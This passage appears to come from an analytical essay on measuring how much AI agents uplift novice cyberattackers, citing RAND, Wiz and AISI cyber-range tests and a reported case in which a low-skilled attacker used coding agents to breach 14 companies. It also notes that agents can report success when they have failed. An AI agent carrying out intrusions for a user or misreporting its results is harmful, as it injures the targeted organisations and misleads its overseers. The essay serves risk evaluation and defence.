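Researchers still have to measure h0, the novices' success rate without AI, because human uplift with complete delegation is s − h0, where s is the agent's success rate. RAND's control group provided that measurement for these challenges. Almost nobody in the group completed the harder chains, so if novices could hand those chains to the 2026 agent and it solved them reliably, human uplift would be close to 100 percentage points. The first trial found almost no uplift on the same chains when novices used chatbots.

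The baseline may not stay that low, because novices can also use open models. Lyptus Research estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about 5.7 months in offensive cyber tasks.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave coding agents vague instructions and left most of the technical work to them. Researchers reconstructed what happened from more than 1,000 recorded sessions. The case shows that someone with little skill can make d equal to 1 outside a test. We can't infer from one case how often such attempts succeed, because attackers who fail are less likely to attract investigators.

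### What is left for the person

Using an AI agent to approximate a novice attacker works only if success in the test requires everything that success in an attack would. In a real attack, someone still has to choose a target, give the agent access and a way to work, and notice when it has failed.

#### Choosing a target

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers have chosen the target and made sure that it has a weakness. A real attacker may spend days on a system with no weakness that the agent can exploit. The security company Wiz tested agents on ten lab environments based on real vulnerabilities. *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that the agents were highly proficient when the researchers directed them to a specific task, but less effective and more expensive with less direction. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may need less help.

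The choice of target also determines how much harm an attack does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that to judge real risk, evaluators must consider not only a model's capability but also whether attackers would adopt the model and what damage they could do. The attacker who used coding agents would score highly on a test that counted successful break-ins, since he got into at least 14 companies, but the records contain no evidence that he made money from them.

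#### Giving the agent access

A novice has to install an agent, pay for it and connect it to whatever it needs. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find this daunting but expect the barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the installation. Testing this with a few dozen beginners would be easy and would give evaluators an estimate of part of d.

The starting position also matters. In a test AISI reported in December 2026, models had to take control of part of a simulated company network and received only that objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the models began on a machine AISI had set up for them, and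 a configuration mistake gave them better access to the network than AISI intended.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so its results would overstate what a novice could do with a public version that refused some requests. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though it noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

#### Recognising failure

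A challenge ends when the agent produces the right flag, but an attacker has no such check. An agent may report success when it has failed, or spend hours on an approach that can't work. Tang and colleagues saw the second problem in agents working alone and in people with little knowledge of the field.

A person with no technical skill may get better results than the agent alone if they can recognise when it has failed. In AISI's spring 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who starts again after each failure has about a 66% chance of succeeding within three attempts (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for someone who believes a false report of success and stops after the first. The agent's success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so evaluators who test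 only the model should report how its success rises with repeated attempts, as well as its rate on a single one.

An attacker can keep retrying without risking detection only if nobody is watching. Neither RAND's challenges nor AISI's December test had people defending the system, and Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Each failed attempt could then reveal the attacker, so it would matter more whether the person knew when to stop. The man who breached 14 companies did not hide his identity. He had one of the agents edit his CV, and the owner of a server he had broken into found the records.
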